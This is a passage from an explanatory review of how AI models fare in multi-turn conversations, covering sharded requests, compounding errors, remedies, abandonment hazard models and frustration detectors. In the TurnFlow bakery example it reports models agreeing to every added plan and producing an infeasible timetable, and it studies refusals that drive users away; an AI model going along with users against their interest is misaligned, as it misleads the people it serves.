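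| What happens | All in one message | Over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Two neutral questions | not tested | 51.0% |
| Change suggested and accepted | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Change suggested and rejected | 84.2% | 47.4% |

These figures are averages over eight models. A rejected suggestion lowered scores by eight points over several messages and by more than seven in a single message, although it should have made no difference. In 60% of the new errors that followed a rejection, the final reply contained the rejected content. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna had to compare the earnings of two people, one of whom made $0.80 per task. The user suggested $0.90 and then withdrew it, but the model still used $0.90.

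Neutral questions lowered scores by 4.4 points on average, but about two thirds of that drop came from the code tasks, where three of the eight models lost 22 to 31 points and the others lost five at most. On database tasks, the average didn't change. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 88% of the code tasks after an accepted change but only 58% after two neutral questions, which is hard to explain as confusion about what the user wanted.

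Newer models also do worse when a request arrives in pieces. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 95% to 77% in maths, from 87% to 41% on commands to software tools, and from 96% to 93% in code. Sonnet 5 fell from 95% to 65% in maths, from 95% to 51% on tool commands, and from 97% to 88% in code. Both models fell least in code, and Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in coding assistants may have made models more reliable there. Developers keep releasing stronger models, so anyone choosing an assistant should rerun the test on the current version.

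The size of the drop also depends on how researchers build the conversation. Tack and colleagues and the Intent-Eval team both took their maths problems from the same collection, but when details came late, GPT 5.5 lost three points in one test and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 in the other. The tests used different models, but their users also behaved differently, with one holding back details twice and the other revealing the whole problem piece by piece.

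### Why so many models score 42% on database tasks

Five of the eight models tested on Intent-Eval's 107 database tasks, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, each solved 45 or 46 when the tasks were given over several messages. They solved between 99 and 106 when each task was given in a single message. Models of such different strength seldom score within one task of each other, so the tasks or the scoring may explain why the multi-message results are so similar.

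Missing information is an unlikely explanation. In Laban and Hayashi's study, the stronger models scored between 80% and 96% on database tasks when all the shards came in one message. The Intent-Eval team inspected 2,317 of the simulated user's messages that should have conveyed a shard, and 98.6% did.

One of the five models, Gemma 4 26B, rose to 64% after training on similar conversations, so 42% isn't a fixed ceiling either. Training may have taught it to follow the user's requirements, or only to put the final query in the expected form, and the scores don't show which. The same doubt applies to the commands for software tools, where the scorer expects function calls and the model's score rose from 40% to 83%.

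An evaluator could find out by checking whether all five models solved the same 45 tasks and reading the failed queries. Until then, it is safer to report the database tasks separately. Without them, the eight-model average still falls from about 92% to 61%.

### One drop, steady decline, or errors that breed errors

"Failures compound" can mean several things, and each requires different data to test. An assistant may do worse on follow-ups than on the opening request, but not get worse from one follow-up to the next. Its performance may drop a little with each turn. Or one mistake may make the next more likely.

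Scoring each reply separately can distinguish the first two. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) had nine models use software tools to handle a vague opening request and two follow-ups from a simulated user. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) gave five models the patients' questions from 238 real exchanges with doctors on Reddit, and had an LLM judge compare the models' answers with the doctors'. The table shows the share of requests that the models resolved in the first study and their average score out of 100 in the second.

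| Test | Opening request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | Next three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolTurns, nine models | 67.9 | 59.7 | 59.0 | not tested |
| ThReadMed-QA, five models | 60.8 | 50.6 | 47.8 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5 alone | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 46.4 |

Most of the loss in both studies comes at the first follow-up, and scores then level off. In ToolTurns, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% to 65.4%, then recovered slightly to 68.6%. Laban and Hayashi found a similar pattern when they split 31 tasks into two to eight shards. Two shards were enough to cause the drop, and finer splitting made little further difference.

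The drop may look larger than it is. Gholami and colleagues point out that their judge isn't given the tool results from earlier requests, so it may mark down an assistant that correctly reuses them. An assistant can also have a small drop and still perform poorly. GPT-5.4-mini lost only two points between the opening request and the second follow-up, but it had the lowest score on the opening request, 57.6%.

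Performance declines steadily when the user keeps changing or discussing the task. In maths, Tack and colleagues found that each additional reveal, revision or switch lowered accuracy a little further, and that switches lowered it most. The Intent-Eval team inserted up to four rounds of discussion into the same tasks. The figures below are averages for four small open-weight models.

| Extra rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
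|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral questions | 47.6% | 44.0% | 41.5% | 40.1% | 39.5% |
| Suggestion made and rejected | 47.6% | 32.2% | 27.1% | 25.9% | 26.8% |

Accuracy slips a little with each neutral question, but with rejected suggestions it falls by 15 points at once and soon levels off. Both declines slow, so doubling the length of a conversation doesn't double the loss.

#### Does one error cause the next?

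Munnangi and Savage report that a wrong answer was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely after another wrong answer as after a correct one. For GPT-5, the chance of a wrong answer was 38.6% after a wrong answer and 6.3% after a correct one. This could be because errors lead to more errors, but it could also be because some conversations are harder than others.

Suppose 80% of conversations are easy, with a 2% chance that each answer is wrong, and 20% are hard, with a 40% chance. Within each conversation, no answer affects later ones. The next answer would still be wrong 34% of the time after a wrong answer but only 7% of the time after a right one, a ratio of nearly five. This is because a conversation with a wrong answer is probably a hard one, not because one error causes the next.

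To test for a causal effect, researchers have to change the earlier replies and compare the later ones. Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier answers with doctors' answers. If bad answers were making later ones worse, scores should have risen. Instead, GPT-5's score at the second follow-up fell from 59.0 to 50.0, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 also did worse. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly improved, by 3.6 points. The researchers conclude that the follow-up questions are simply harder. The doctors' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386, so the models may also have scored lower because they copied the doctors' brevity and left out points the judge was looking for.

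Other experiments do show earlier messages causing later failures. One example is the gap between the recap and concatenated conditions in the sharded test. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides another, using a benchmark of 490 scenarios in which a simulated user reacts to the assistant's replies. The researchers took scenarios that one model passed and another failed, and gave each model the other's conversation up to the final reply. Models that had failed now passed 62.5% of the time, and models that had passed now failed 60.4% of the time. No results changed when a model received its own earlier conversation again.

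A conversation can therefore cause a model to fail or help it recover. In a typical *TurnFlow* scenario, a bakery with two part-time employees keeps adding plans, such as daily deliveries, catering and subscription boxes, and finally asks for a timetable. The right answer is that the bakery can't do it all. Each addition seems reasonable, and a model that has agreed to every one tends to produce the timetable. The nine models passed only about 25% of scenarios like this, compared with 87% to 96% of those that mainly required keeping track of details.

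*TurnFlow* scores only the final reply, so it can't show when a conversation went wrong. But the researchers also took 320 cases that models had consistently failed and put all the user's information into one message. The models then passed half of them. The same change also turned some passes into failures, so spreading a task over several messages sometimes helps. Of the scenarios that models had originally passed, only 55% of those with a growing plan remained passes, as did only 3 of the 22 in which the user's goal had changed.

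The evidence is strongest for a drop at the first follow-up. Steady decline depends on the user continuing to revise or discuss the task. Earlier replies can cause later errors when the assistant is building up a single answer, but the medical results suggest that this matters less when each question needs its own answer. In the medical conversations, more than half of wrong answers were followed by one that was at least partly right, although Laban and Hayashi say that models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover".

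### Remedies and who pays for them

The simplest remedy is to repeat the requirements. In the sharded test, a recap at the end recovered 44% of the lost accuracy for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Repeating everything in each message recovered 31% for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. However, a recap only works in the last message, and neither the user nor the software can identify that message in advance.

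The user's burden depends on who does the repeating. In the snowball problem, a user who restates everything each time writes 15 shards instead of 5, or 55 instead of 10. If the chat software adds the reminder automatically, the user writes nothing extra, but the software has to work out which requirements still apply.

Tack and colleagues tested both halves of that problem with GPT 5.5 on database queries. A standing instruction to reread the conversation helped somewhat, but an exact statement of what the user currently wanted helped more. When the user switched tasks, that statement raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single message. The researchers could supply the statement because they had written the conversation, whereas real software would have to infer it. *TurnFlow* tested prompts for tracking requirements, running summaries and self-correction, and none raised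 the overall pass rate by more than 0.6%.

Laban and Hayashi also advise users to ask the assistant to consolidate everything said so far, then start a new chat. This can rescue a failing conversation, but the user has to notice that it is failing, check the summary for mistakes, paste it into the new chat and read another answer. As with any restart, coding the two chats separately would hide this effort.

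Another approach is to remove the assistant's old replies from the text sent to the model. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a user asks for code that groups data by one method and later asks for a different method. When the text included the first reply, the model carried over a setting that only suited the first method, and the new code had a bug. The code was correct when that reply was removed.

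The researchers tried this on real chats with four models, using GPT-5 to judge the results. Replacing each old reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers at least as good as those from the full history, with about an eighth of the text. It also made the typical reply about 25% shorter, so users had less to read. Deleting the whole history, including the user's own messages, made the answers much worse.

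This method lowers the developer's computing costs but can create extra work for the user. If a user writes "The second one is not working" after the software has discarded the list, the assistant can't identify the item, and the user will have to paste the list back in. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to decide when the model needs its old replies.

Training the model requires no extra work from the user. Intent-Eval used two copies of the same model, a teacher that received the complete, up-to-date task in a single message and a student that received the whole conversation. The student was trained to match the teacher's predictions as it wrote its final answer. This raised four models' average accuracy in multi-message conversations from 40.3% to 51.1%, while ordinary training on the teacher's correct answers raised it to 47.4%.

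The new method raised accuracy by 21 points on commands to software tools, but by much less on code. After a rejected suggestion, it did no better than ordinary training, and one model's maths score in that condition fell from 38% to 23%. The method also needs a complete statement of each task, which is available in a benchmark but not in a real chat log.

Making a model less random by lowering its temperature setting hardly improves reliability when the request is sharded. With the full request, Laban and Hayashi cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 by lowering the temperature to zero. With the sharded request, unreliability stayed at around 30 even when they also set the simulated user's temperature to zero. A difference of one word early on can still send a conversation in another direction.

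### Falling accuracy is not a measure of burden

These tests score the assistant's answers, not the user's effort in getting them, and the two can move separately.

Suppose two assistants both solve the snowball problem after all five shards, and the user's five messages are 12 tokens each. Assistant A asks a 20-token question after each of the first four messages and then gives a 150-token answer. Assistant B makes a 150-token attempt after every message, and only the last is right. Both score 100. The weighted token measure from the section on logs counts each token read as half a token written, so the user's effort is 60 + 0.5 × 230 = 175 with A and 60 + 0.5 × 750 = 435 with B.

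A remedy can improve accuracy but also add to the user's burden, as when users repeat all their requirements in every message. In the medical test, GPT-5 scored highest and wrote the longest answers, about six times the length of the doctors', but its score doesn't account for the extra reading.

Accuracy also doesn't measure what happens after a wrong answer. A user might correct it in five words, spend another ten turns on it, or never notice it and have problems later because of it. Most of the tests end before any of this happens, and a simulated user doesn't get tired or annoyed as a person might.

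The tests would come closer to measuring burden if the simulation continued after a wrong final answer, with the simulated user pointing out the error until the assistant gets it right or reaches a fixed limit. The evaluator can then report how many extra user turns each task needed and how much the user had to write and read, listing tasks that reached the limit separately. Running the same tasks with the full request in a single message gives a baseline for calculating how much extra effort comes from spreading the request over several turns.

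## Measuring when users give up

Real users can leave a conversation at any turn, whereas a simulated user continues until the script ends. Abandonment means leaving with the goal unmet. To measure it, an evaluator has to know what the user wanted and whether they got it, but a chat log often shows only that the messages stopped.

### What counts as abandonment

The table lists some ways the train conversation could end.

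| What the user does | Label |
|---|---|
| Books the train that arrives at 11:40 and never writes back | Finished |
| Goes to lunch after the offer of the 14:10 arrival and carries on an hour later | Paused |
| Drops the train and asks the same assistant about hotels | Dropped the task |
| Opens a new chat and types the request again | Restarted |
| Closes the window and books on the railway's website | Switched tools |
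| Closes the window and stays at home | Gave up |
| Books the train that arrives at 14:10, having misread the time | Unnoticed failure |
| Closes the window because the meeting in Paris is off | Goal withdrawn |

Restarting, switching tools and giving up all count as abandonment, because the user left the conversation without finding a suitable train. Each should still have its own figure, because someone who restarts is still working on the task, and someone who switches tools may soon get a ticket elsewhere.

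A user who gives up on a train request and asks about hotels has abandoned a task but not the conversation, so it is better to label each goal than each chat. Shao and colleagues classified this behaviour as "no recovery". They found restarts in only 0.8% of the conversations with friction, but they counted only restarts within the same chat thread.

An unnoticed failure also leaves the goal unmet, but the user hasn't given up. It belongs in a count of wrong answers.

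The abandonment rate also depends on how experienced the users are. People interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) described restarting conversations and trying one language model after another when an assistant went wrong. Abandonment was especially common among inexperienced users, who didn't know they could give the assistant feedback. An assistant with many newcomers might therefore lose more users than an equally good one with experienced users.

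### Labelling an ending

Coders can work through each ending in this order:

1. Write down the goal from the user's messages, before reading how the conversation ended.
2. Decide whether any reply met the goal, using an answer key if there is one.
3. Look for evidence from the user, such as "I'll take that one" or "forget it".
4. Check whether the user returned to the same task within a set time, in this chat or another.
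5. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, label the ending "unknown".

The last rule keeps guesses from being reported as findings. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which an assistant gave purchase advice. In 49 of them, the user sent no relevant later message, so the paper treats the outcome as unobserved. One user rejected the suggested accommodation because of its cost and location. The paper counts this as rejecting those options, not as giving up, because the user may have kept looking.

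Users often leave without saying goodbye, so a missing farewell is not evidence that something went wrong. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) analysed three sets of conversations and found farewells in only 11.5% to 23.2% of them, depending on the set. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so their absence is especially normal in short ones.

The time limit in the fourth rule should come from data on how long users stay away. In *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies*, Li, Yeh and colleagues (2020) studied three months of 2017 logs from a Taiwanese bank's chatbot. They counted an absence of between 30 minutes and ten days as a pause and anything longer as abandonment. About four fifths of returning users came back within ten days. Of the users who had been away longer than that by the end of June, 94.5% did not return in the remaining month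 of the log.

A longer limit makes the label more certain but reduces the number of failures that can be labeled. With a ten-day limit, nobody can label the failures in the last ten days of the log. Li and colleagues also measured whether people returned to the chatbot at all, which differs from returning to a task. Someone who uses an assistant every day may come back an hour later with a new question and never mention the train again.

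### Checking the labels

The most direct check is to ask users why they left. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) asked people why they had abandoned web searches, both as they left and in a later survey. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five cases had nothing to do with satisfaction.

An exit question for an assistant could offer five answers: the user got what they needed, will come back later, will try elsewhere, has given up, or no longer needs it. People who leave in annoyance may be the least likely to answer. Comparing the number of corrections in conversations where users did and didn't answer gives some idea of how skewed the answers are.

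The user's messages are a weaker guide. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to detect dissatisfaction from what users wrote, and compared the results with the users' own reports. Users reported dissatisfaction in 17.8% of cases, so random guessing would score about 17.8% on the measure used (the area under the precision-recall curve), where perfect detection scores 100%. In English conversations, the best models beat random guessing by up to 15 points.

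If asking isn't possible, people can label a sample of the doubtful endings and train a program to label the rest. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a US telecommunications company whose customers typed messages to human agents. Customers could describe their problem while waiting for an agent. Some never wrote again after an agent joined, either because the agent's answer was all they needed or because they had already left.

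The company knew that 5.1% of customers had abandoned the queue because it could see that they had closed the app. Another 24.4% of conversations ended in a way that didn't show whether the customer had left or been served, so the true abandonment rate was between 5.1% and 29.5%. The researchers read 650 of these ambiguous conversations and judged that 308 customers had left and 342 had been served. A classifier trained on most of this sample then labelled 51.8% of all the ambiguous conversations as abandoned. This raised the estimated total to 17.7%, more than three times the company's figure.

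The classifier's mistakes probably make that estimate slightly too high. In testing, it caught 85% of real abandonments but also flagged 24% of the customers who had been served. An evaluator who knows these two rates can correct the total:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (0.518 − 0.24) / (0.85 − 0.24), or about 46%. The hand-labelled sample gives 47%. Either figure puts total abandonment between 16% and 17%.

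### Failures that users never mention

Potts and Sudhof looked for silent failures on a much larger scale. They drew 100,000 English conversations at random from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from April 2023 to May 2024, after removing immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit. Claude Opus 4.6 then labelled whether each conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted.

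| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible (the user gave no overt sign) | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible (the user reacted) | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed (the user reacted to some problems only) | 5,557 | 9% |

The researchers sorted the silent failures into eight types, and one conversation could belong to several. The most common was the walkaway, an unresolved conversation that ends without a complaint. The next two were the "silent mismatch", a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask, and the "confidence trap", a wrong answer that the user accepts and is content with, at least for a while. Of these three, only the walkaway describes a user giving up.

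The walkaway label is hard to apply. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each read the transcripts, their agreement on it had a kappa of only 0.16. Potts and Sudhof therefore had three models first tag each conversation for 63 possible signals, such as the user repeating a request. The labelling models then saw only a short report of those tags, and kappa rose to 0.81. Because both models were now reading the same report, the higher kappa means that they interpreted it alike. It doesn't confirm that the users had really given up, since nobody asked them.

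The definition also requires that the user send no further message, which is true of every single-turn conversation. These conversations made up 63% of the sample, and for them the walkaway label means little more than that the judge found the reply inadequate. In the longer conversations, where only half of the failures were silent, the label still appeared in over 65% of cases.

Potts and Sudhof repeated 2,000 of the single-message prompts with four newer models, and the failure rate fell to under 10%. This drop is informative, even though one of the four, Opus 4.6, also graded the replies, including its own. Most of the remaining failures were again labelled invisible, and the walkaway was still among the most common types. But no user read the new replies, so the lack of complaints about them is uninformative.

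### Does silence mean satisfaction?

Web search researchers have dealt with the same ambiguity. They call a search abandoned if the user clicks on nothing, and usually take that as a sign of dissatisfaction. Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues point out in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* that many of these users are satisfied. They call this good abandonment. For example, someone who searches for the weather can read the temperature on the results page and leave.

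An assistant's reply is often all the user wanted. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026), which discusses conversational agents for older adults, raises the question of whether people have to respond at all once they have the information. One participant asked, "Do I have to do anything or will it *just work?*"

This objection is about how often a conversation had failed when the user showed no sign of a problem. The 79% doesn't answer it, because that figure is the share of failures that were silent. Potts and Sudhof's counts allow a rough estimate. Users showed no sign of a problem in 86,811 conversations (37,443 without a failure and 49,368 silent failures), so the judge labeled 57% of these as failures.

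Users themselves report far fewer failures. The students studied by Ojewale and colleagues reported that only 12% of their single-turn conversations failed. The two figures come from different models and different people, but they could differ even for the same conversations, since a user can be satisfied with a wrong answer that a judge would catch. In the contact centre, just under half of the ambiguous silences were abandonment, but those customers had been waiting in a queue, and an assistant usually replies quickly.

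Silence after a single good reply is therefore more likely to mean success than failure, especially with newer models. Silence after a failed correction is a stronger sign that the user gave up. Even the share of ambiguous endings ranged from 3% to 70% across the 17 companies that Castellanos and colleagues examined, so evaluators can't use a published percentage to estimate how many of one company's silent endings are abandonments. They need a labelled sample or exit questions from the assistant's own users.

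### A simple model of giving up

A small model helps show how trouble, repair and patience combine. Suppose a task needs *n* user turns if all goes well. At each of these turns, trouble arises with chance *p*. The user then tries to repair it, and each attempt works with chance *r*. After a failed attempt, the user gives up with chance *h* and otherwise tries again. Here *h* is a hazard, meaning the chance that a user who is still in the conversation gives up at that point.

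Let R be the chance that a given trouble is eventually resolved. Either the first attempt works, or it fails, the user stays, and they are back where they started:

R = r + (1 − r)(1 − h)R

Solving for R gives:

R = r / (r + (1 − r)h)

The user gets past each planned turn unless trouble arises and stays unresolved, which has the chance p(1 − R). The chance of completing all *n* turns is therefore:

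completion = (1 − p(1 − R))ⁿ

After each attempt, there is a chance of r + (1 − r)h that the user stops trying, either because the attempt succeeded or because they left. The average number of attempts per trouble is therefore 1 divided by that chance. The table compares two assistants on a ten-turn task, with a 10% chance of trouble at each turn and a 20% chance that the user leaves after each failed attempt.

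| Chance that a repair works | Troubles resolved | Attempts per trouble | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 88% | 1.5 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 2.8 | 63% |

The two assistants cause trouble equally often, so a test that scores only first attempts would give them the same score. But users of the second make nearly twice as many repair attempts per trouble and are more than three times as likely to leave without finishing. Halving the second assistant's rate of trouble to 5% would raise its completion rate to 80%, which is still lower than the rate the first achieves through better repair.

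A count of repairs can mislead because it can fall when users give up sooner. In the model, if users of the second assistant left after half of all failed attempts, completion would fall to 50%, and the number of logged attempts per trouble would fall from 2.8 to 1.7.

*UXBench Pro* (2026) provides a starting point for a realistic value of *r*. It gave assistants conversations in which a real reply had failed, and an automated judge decided whether their new replies were satisfactory. The overall rate of satisfactory replies was 43%. Using this rate for *r* and leaving the other values unchanged gives a completion rate of about 81%.

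### Where the model breaks down

The formula assumes that the three chances are independent of what happened earlier and are the same at every turn, for every user and for every kind of trouble, none of which is quite true.

Some troubles are easier to repair than others. In *UXBench Pro*, assistants repaired 55% of factual errors but only 33% of overlong replies and 32% of formatting problems. The user's approach matters too. Shao and colleagues found that friction led to clarification, refinement or learning in 81.5% of cases where users challenged the model's reasoning, but in only 61.8% of all direct repair attempts. Because of this variation, using an average repair rate makes the forecast too optimistic. If half of all troubles have a repair rate of 0.6 and half have 0.2, completion is 75%, but the formula gives 79% when the average of 0.4 is used.

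Trouble also comes in clusters, because some tasks are harder than others and one misunderstanding can lead to another. Suppose half of the second assistant's conversations have no trouble and the other half have a 20% chance of it at each turn. The average chance per turn is still 10%, but completion rises from 63% to 70%, and only users with hard tasks give up.

Users' patience also changes with repeated failures. Li and colleagues looked at what users of the banking chatbot did each time the conversation failed to progress. At the first failure, 14.9% left for more than ten days, and at a second consecutive failure, 25.9% did. Among users who had sat through four failures in a row, the chance of leaving dropped sharply.

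Users may be less likely to leave after four failures because the impatient ones have already left, rather than because anyone has grown more patient. Suppose half of all users have a 5% chance of leaving after each failed attempt and the other half have a 35% chance. After the first failure, 20% of all users leave. Patient users then make up a larger share of those who remain, so 17% of them leave after the second failure and 15% of the rest after the third, even though no individual's chance of leaving has changed.

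The banking data also contradicts the model's assumption that every user tries at least one repair. If 15% of users leave as soon as trouble appears, the chance of resolving a trouble is 0.85 × R, and completion falls from 89% to 78% for the better assistant and from 63% to 58% for the worse one.

The exact rates from the bank won't carry over to today's assistants. The bank's chatbot was an older kind that matched each message to a fixed list of intents, and its users could easily turn to a website or a branch instead. The model is still useful for exploring what would happen if repair improved or users ran out of patience, but forecasting real abandonment requires probabilities measured on the assistant's own users.

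### Estimating the hazard from a log

The hazard at a turn is the number of users who give up there divided by the number still in the conversation at that turn. The table shows invented data for 100 conversations with labelled endings. In a conversation abandoned at user turn 2, the user sent two messages, read the second reply and left with the goal unmet.

| User turn | Still in the conversation | Abandoned | Finished | Hazard |
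|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 25 | 5 / 100 = 5% |
| 2 | 70 | 7 | 21 | 7 / 70 = 10% |
| 3 | 42 | 6 | 12 | 6 / 42 = 14% |

The other 24 conversations go on to a fourth user turn.

Fewer people gave up at turn 3 than at turn 2, but the hazard rose because fewer were left. In the banking study, users were also more likely to leave after a second failure in a row than after the first. Far fewer users reached a second failure, however, so just under 30% of those who abandoned the chatbot left at that point, compared with 45% after a single failure.

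With so few conversations, the estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the hazard runs from about 2% to 11% at turn 1 and from 7% to 28% at turn 3, so the rise could be due to chance.

Doubtful labels can matter even more. If 10 of the 25 conversations marked as finished at turn 1 ended silently and might have been abandoned instead, the hazard at that turn could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. Evaluators should calculate the hazards twice, once counting every unknown ending as finished and once counting them all as abandoned.

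To find out what raises the hazard, an analyst can use logistic regression, which estimates how several factors change the odds of an event. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to model when AI agents make a particular choice, and its version is easy to adapt to model when users leave. The data has one row for each turn in each conversation, marked 1 if the user left at that turn and 0 otherwise. The invented log would have 100 + 70 + 42 = 212 rows, 18 of them marked 1. Each row can also record the assistant, the length of the last reply and whether the last repair failed. If a failed repair doubles the odds of leaving, a hazard of 10% becomes about 18%.

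Rows from the same user are not independent, so the analysis has to group them by user. A failed repair may also be a sign of a hard task, and the regression would then wrongly attribute departures caused by the task to the failed repair.

### Finishing is a competing event

Hazards come from survival analysis, a set of methods for studying the time until an event. Researchers often can't follow everyone until the event happens. For example, a patient may still be alive when a medical study ends. *Survival analysis for user disengagement prediction* (2022) explains that these methods still use data from such people, who are called censored. Their outcomes are missing, unlike those of users who finish.

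If the invented log stopped after turn 3, the 24 open conversations would be censored, because their users might still give up later. But users in the 58 finished conversations have what they came for and can no longer give up. Finishing is therefore a competing event, meaning one that prevents the event being studied.

Standard survival software will treat finished conversations as censored if the analyst doesn't mark them as something else. It then multiplies the chances of staying at each turn:

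1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.857) = 27%

This is the abandonment rate if nobody could finish and everyone had to face all three hazards. The real rate weights each hazard by the share of users who were still there to face it:

(1.00 × 0.05) + (0.70 × 0.10) + (0.42 × 0.143) = 18%

This matches the count of users who gave up, 18 of 100. The mistake penalizes efficient assistants most. If an assistant finished more tasks at the first turn and its hazards stayed the same, fewer users would give up, but the first calculation would still give 27%.

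The opposite mistake is to treat the end of the data as the end of use. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) used donated chat histories from 36 students to model the time until each one "disengaged". But every history ended when the student donated it, so someone who used ChatGPT the next day would still appear to have left. The paper acknowledges this and warns against reading its results as forecasts.

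### Does a failure make users leave?

Even correctly estimated hazards don't show that an assistant's behaviour made users leave. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) found a way to test this for refusals without an experiment. Because replies vary by chance, the same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Comparing what users did next estimates the refusal's effect, as long as chance, rather than a hidden difference between the requests, decided who was refused.

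The study used public logs from 15 models to measure whether users sent another message after the first reply. It had enough data for precise estimates in 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven, a refusal made users less likely to write again, by 2.9 percentage points for one set of GPT-4o conversations and by 17.4 for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect. In one of those, GPT-3.5-turbo, users seemed, if anything, more likely to continue after a refusal. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users retrying the same request.

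However, whether users write again is an imperfect measure of abandonment. A user who leaves after a full answer may be satisfied, while one who leaves after a refusal probably didn't get what they wanted. Both groups could stop writing at the same rate even if refusals caused many users to give up, so the study's figures may understate the effect. Users who retried a refused request stayed in the conversation, but retrying added to their work.

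The same comparison could test other events that vary by chance, such as a needless question or an overlong reply. Asking a random sample of users an exit question would show how many of those who left had what they needed.

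## Measuring frustration and distress

Users who stay until a task succeeds may still end the conversation annoyed, tired or upset. These states have different causes and need different measures.

Annoyance is a brief reaction to something the assistant did, as when the train user says "as I already said". Fatigue builds up over repeated corrections, even if no single one is irritating. Distress is more serious, and vulnerable users are often already distressed when the conversation starts. A user can feel all three at once.

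| Measure | Annoyance | Fatigue | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Best choice: one question right after a reply | Best choice: a tiredness rating before and after | Tested questionnaires, with support available |
| Wording cues | Catch open anger only | Repeated requests show the work, not the tiredness | Catch plain statements but miss hints |
| Classifiers | Good for trends, after a check against users' ratings | No good evidence yet | Can pick out conversations for a person to review |
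| LLM judges | As for classifiers, if they read the whole conversation | Can count repeated corrections | Can score the assistant's replies against an expert standard |
| Expert review | Rarely worth the cost | Rarely worth the cost | Sets the standard for a good reply and checks alarms |
| Follow-up after days or weeks | Unnecessary | Shows whether the user now avoids the assistant | Best choice for lasting effects |

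NASA-TLX has only one frustration rating, so it can't separate the three.

### Fatigue from repeated correction

Wani (2026), in *RecalibrateGPT*, asked 12 heavy users of AI assistants to describe their frustrations and the corrections they retyped most often. Their 96 examples fell into four types:

- Retyping fatigue comes from restating the same requirements when the answers stray from them.
- Scanning fatigue comes from rereading replies to find the one line that matters.
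- Decision paralysis sets in when users keep asking follow-up questions because they can't tell which option to pick.
- Context drift is the struggle to keep a conversation on its original goal.

A conversation log can show when a user has to repeat facts or read long replies. Decision paralysis is harder to spot, because a user who can't choose looks much like one who wants to know more.

The four types are a useful source of interview questions, but they aren't a tested scale. Wani sorted the examples alone, the participants wrote them from memory, and nobody measured how tired they were. Wani also designed a tool to relieve the same four types. In a second study, the 12 participants compared screens from a simulated healthcare conversation and rated the workload on NASA-TLX at 2.7 out of 7 with the tool and 5.4 without it. They didn't have a long conversation in which fatigue could build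 up, and NASA-TLX has no fatigue scale.

A more direct method is to ask people how tired they feel before the first message and after the last. Anyone may tire after half an hour at a screen, so a study of an error-prone assistant should include a comparison group that spends the same time in a conversation without errors. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, a difference between the groups shows that the errors caused the extra fatigue.

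### Detecting frustration in text

*Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) tested several frustration detectors on real conversations with an automated system that booked appointments and directed people to the right department. Three annotators read 555 conversations and marked the user as frustrated in about a third of them. Their initial agreement was moderate (kappa 0.48).

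| Detector | Precision (alarms that were right) | Recall (frustrated conversations found) |
|---|---|---|
| List of swear words, insults and negative words | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Sentiment classifier, last message only | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment classifier, whole conversation | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Classifier trained on signs of a failing dialogue | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 0.74 | 0.96 |
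| GPT-4o with instructions and two examples | 0.92 | 0.66 |

The word list had perfect precision, but it flagged only one or two conversations. These users wrote about three tokens per message and mostly showed frustration by repeating themselves. The sentiment classifier did little better than chance on whole conversations, where flagging every one would have given a precision of about 0.33. The system's apologies caused classification errors.

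GPT-4o detected frustration much better from the whole conversation than from the last message alone. But all the detectors tended to misclassify a series of refusals as frustration, such as when a user calmly turns down one appointment time after another. Giving GPT-4o two examples made it miss more frustrated users but raise fewer false alarms. The version with examples is therefore better suited to a system that interrupts people, and the version without them to finding conversations to read.

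Precision also depends on how common frustration is. GPT-4o, given only instructions, wrongly flagged 17% of the calm conversations. If only 5% of conversations showed frustration, its precision would fall from 74% to about 23%.

Detectors scored lower when users supplied the labels. Saito and colleagues used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. GPT-5.1, a later model than GPT-4o, scored about 26% when given the user's next message, against 17.8% for random guessing. Its score fell to about 20% when it was also given the assistant's reply, perhaps because it mistook ordinary changes of subject for dissatisfaction. The two studies used different conversations and measures, and GPT-5.1 saw far less of each conversation, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, testing a detector against annotators' labels shows only how well it finds frustration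 that an onlooker can see.

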